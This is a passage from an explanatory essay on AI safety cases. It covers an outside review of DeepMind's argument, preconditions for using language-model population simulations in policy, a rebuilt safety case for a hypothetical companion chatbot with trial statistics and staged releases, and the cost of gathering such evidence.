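Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but found that it had not defined severe harm in its main claim or specified whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

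The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to challenge the first step. It was also a joint failure, since one update reached millions of machines at once.

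Barrett and colleagues weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. They reported no numbers, because the probabilities would have been too subjective, and they found the discussion that the exercise prompted more useful than its output.

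In the chatbot example, an average change of zero is equally likely whether the chatbot harms nobody or harms 10% of users and helps the rest, so it doesn't favour either possibility. By contrast, the probability of finding no serious cases among 300 randomly chosen users is 74% if the true rate is 0.1% and 5% if it is 1%, so finding none favours the lower rate by a factor of 15.

DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that the company neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They also recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since developers keep making models more capable.

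The reviewers worked from public documents, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not establish whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company, but outsiders who have to rely on the conclusion still don't have it.

### Conditions for simulating people

When a simulator represents people, the people themselves may notice errors that engineers miss. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, make this part of a proposal for governments that use language models to simulate whole populations. Their three conditions have no legal force:

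- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings.
- The people simulated should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes, check the results against their own experience, and have a formal way to contest them.
- Every important choice should have a named person or organization behind it, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

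Luo and colleagues also want developers to disclose which differences between people a model can't capture. If nobody can validate the simulation for some group, the developer should restrict it to other groups and record the exclusion prominently. For a product, excluding the group from the simulation is not enough. If a safety case excludes isolated users from its simulation but they can still download the chatbot, the developer must test the chatbot on them in some other way or keep them from using it.

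Officials can check a simulator's predictions against what happens under the policy they adopt, and errors there are valid evidence against the simulator. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that ordinary checks of predictive accuracy do not work for policy simulations, on the grounds that nobody observes what would have happened under the rejected policies.

They also point out that an accurate simulation of people can be used to harm them. A simulator that correctly predicted which users would become dependent on the chatbot could help the developer protect them. A company that earns money from time spent in the app could use the same predictions to find its most profitable customers. Independent validation would not prevent this, so access to the simulator needs its own controls.

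### The chatbot's safety case, rebuilt

Suppose the developer starts again with the three claims. It asks each new user whether they have other people to talk to, and measures distress every week instead of only at the start and end. Anyone whose score rises sharply gets help from a human counsellor and leaves the trial, and the developer counts that person as having become seriously worse.

The trial of the original chatbot would soon end, because about 30 of the first 300 users would be isolated and almost all of those 30 would be heading for a rise of more than 20 points. The developer then adds the safeguard that refers isolated users to human help and begins a new trial with new users. The table sets out the rebuilt safety case.

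| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of all users get seriously worse | At most one serious case among 475 randomly chosen users | People at risk refuse to join, or drop out |
| At most 1% of isolated users get seriously worse | At most one serious case among 475 isolated users | Some isolated users say that they are not |
| Widespread failures occur in at most 1% of weeks | Each update reaches 1% of users first, and staff can reverse it | An outside event changes what everyone types on the same day |

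The argument from the evidence to the first two claims is that future users will resemble the trial's users and use the same version for the same length of time. The developer chose participants at random from people who signed up, which supports the comparison as long as the same kinds of people sign up. The claim about isolated users is less fragile in one way, because their rate of serious deterioration can stay the same even if their share of all users doubles after an advertising campaign.

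Dropouts raise the most serious doubt. If 20 of the 475 isolated users stop answering and the developer assumes the worst outcome for each of them, the rate could be above 4%, and the claim fails. Trials of apps usually lose far more people than that. The developer therefore has to trace those who leave, by telephone if necessary, or make a weaker claim.

False answers about isolation are easier to check. The developer can interview a random sample of users who said they have people to talk to. If many are isolated, the referral safeguard isn't reaching everyone it should, whatever the trial found among users who answered truthfully.

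The third claim rests mainly on design, since no trial of reasonable length could show it. Releasing updates in stages limits how many users a faulty update can reach, and would have contained a failure like CrowdStrike's. Staged releases don't help when a disaster in the news brings thousands of frightened people to the chatbot in one evening. To prepare for that, the developer can write scenarios, replay real conversations from earlier emergencies and make sure that human help has spare capacity. This evidence is weaker than the trial, so the safety case should present the claim as an engineering judgement, not a measured rate.

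The developer also decides in advance what would stop deployment, here a second serious case among the 475 isolated users. The trial ends as soon as that second case occurs, even if the average user is improving. The developer can change the chatbot and try again but has to report every failed trial, because an unsafe chatbot with a 5% chance of passing each trial has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

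A system can pass its trial and still harm many people. With a million users, a 1% limit allows 10,000 serious cases. Every member of a group that makes up one in 1,000 users could get seriously worse without breaking the overall limit, and no other claim would cover the group unless someone had thought to name it. The safety case therefore has to include monitoring after release and an expiry condition. A new model, a new age group or a longer period of use would each require new evidence.

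The simulator does not appear in the table. It can help in choosing which groups to name and which conversations to examine, but neither the 1% limits nor the decision to deploy depends on its rollouts.

### Whether developers can afford this evidence

A small company could reasonably object that it can't pay for such a trial. It would have to screen about 4,750 randomly chosen users to find 475 isolated ones, then follow those 475 for the whole period. Testing for rarer harms costs more. To support a claim that at most one user in 10,000 gets seriously worse, the company would have to follow about 30,000 users and find no cases. The delay would also deprive people of a chatbot that helps most of its users.

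British safety law addresses this conflict by requiring developers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that developers can stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle limits how far a developer must reduce a risk, so it can justify leaving out an expensive safeguard, but it can't make up for missing evidence. A company that can afford to follow only 300 people can claim a rate below 1%, if the results support it, but not one below 0.01%.

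A staged release can make the evidence easier to gather. After n users without a serious case, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. If the next stage admits another n users, the expected number of serious cases among them is then at most about three, however large n is. Each stage doubles the total, so a company that starts with 300 users passes a million after twelve further stages. If each stage takes three months, those twelve stages take three years, which many companies would find too long. They could expand faster and accept more cases per stage, but they would be making that choice explicitly. The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that the company detects serious cases, so the company still has to follow up with users.

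Outside review takes less effort. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months, which is little for a company the size of Google, but that covered only one round of comments on a published document.

A simulator doesn't have to meet these standards to be useful. Developers can use it to look for hazards and then check each one in the real world, an approach Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". For example, if a simulated user cancels dinner with a friend to keep talking to the chatbot, the developer has a reason to ask 300 real users whether they have done the same, which costs far less than a trial. The simulator doesn't have to produce such rollouts at the right frequency. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, supports this more modest role. It found that simulated people are hard to validate but can become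 useful to planners under the right working conditions.

Simulators used to find hazards this way also raise many false alarms. In the replication of psychology and management experiments that recovered up to 81% of the human effects, language models also showed an effect in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, according to Hullman and colleagues. If a single model had both rates, its alarms would be worthless, because it would raise them about as often for absent effects as for real ones. Simulators are more reliable for large effects. In another set of experiments, a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

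A developer who has money for 20 real checks should therefore spend it on hazards that would cause severe harm and for which there is some evidence besides the rollouts, such as a user complaint or a known mechanism. The money saved by not checking unlikely alarms can pay for follow-up of real users, who may be harmed in ways that never occurred in a rollout.
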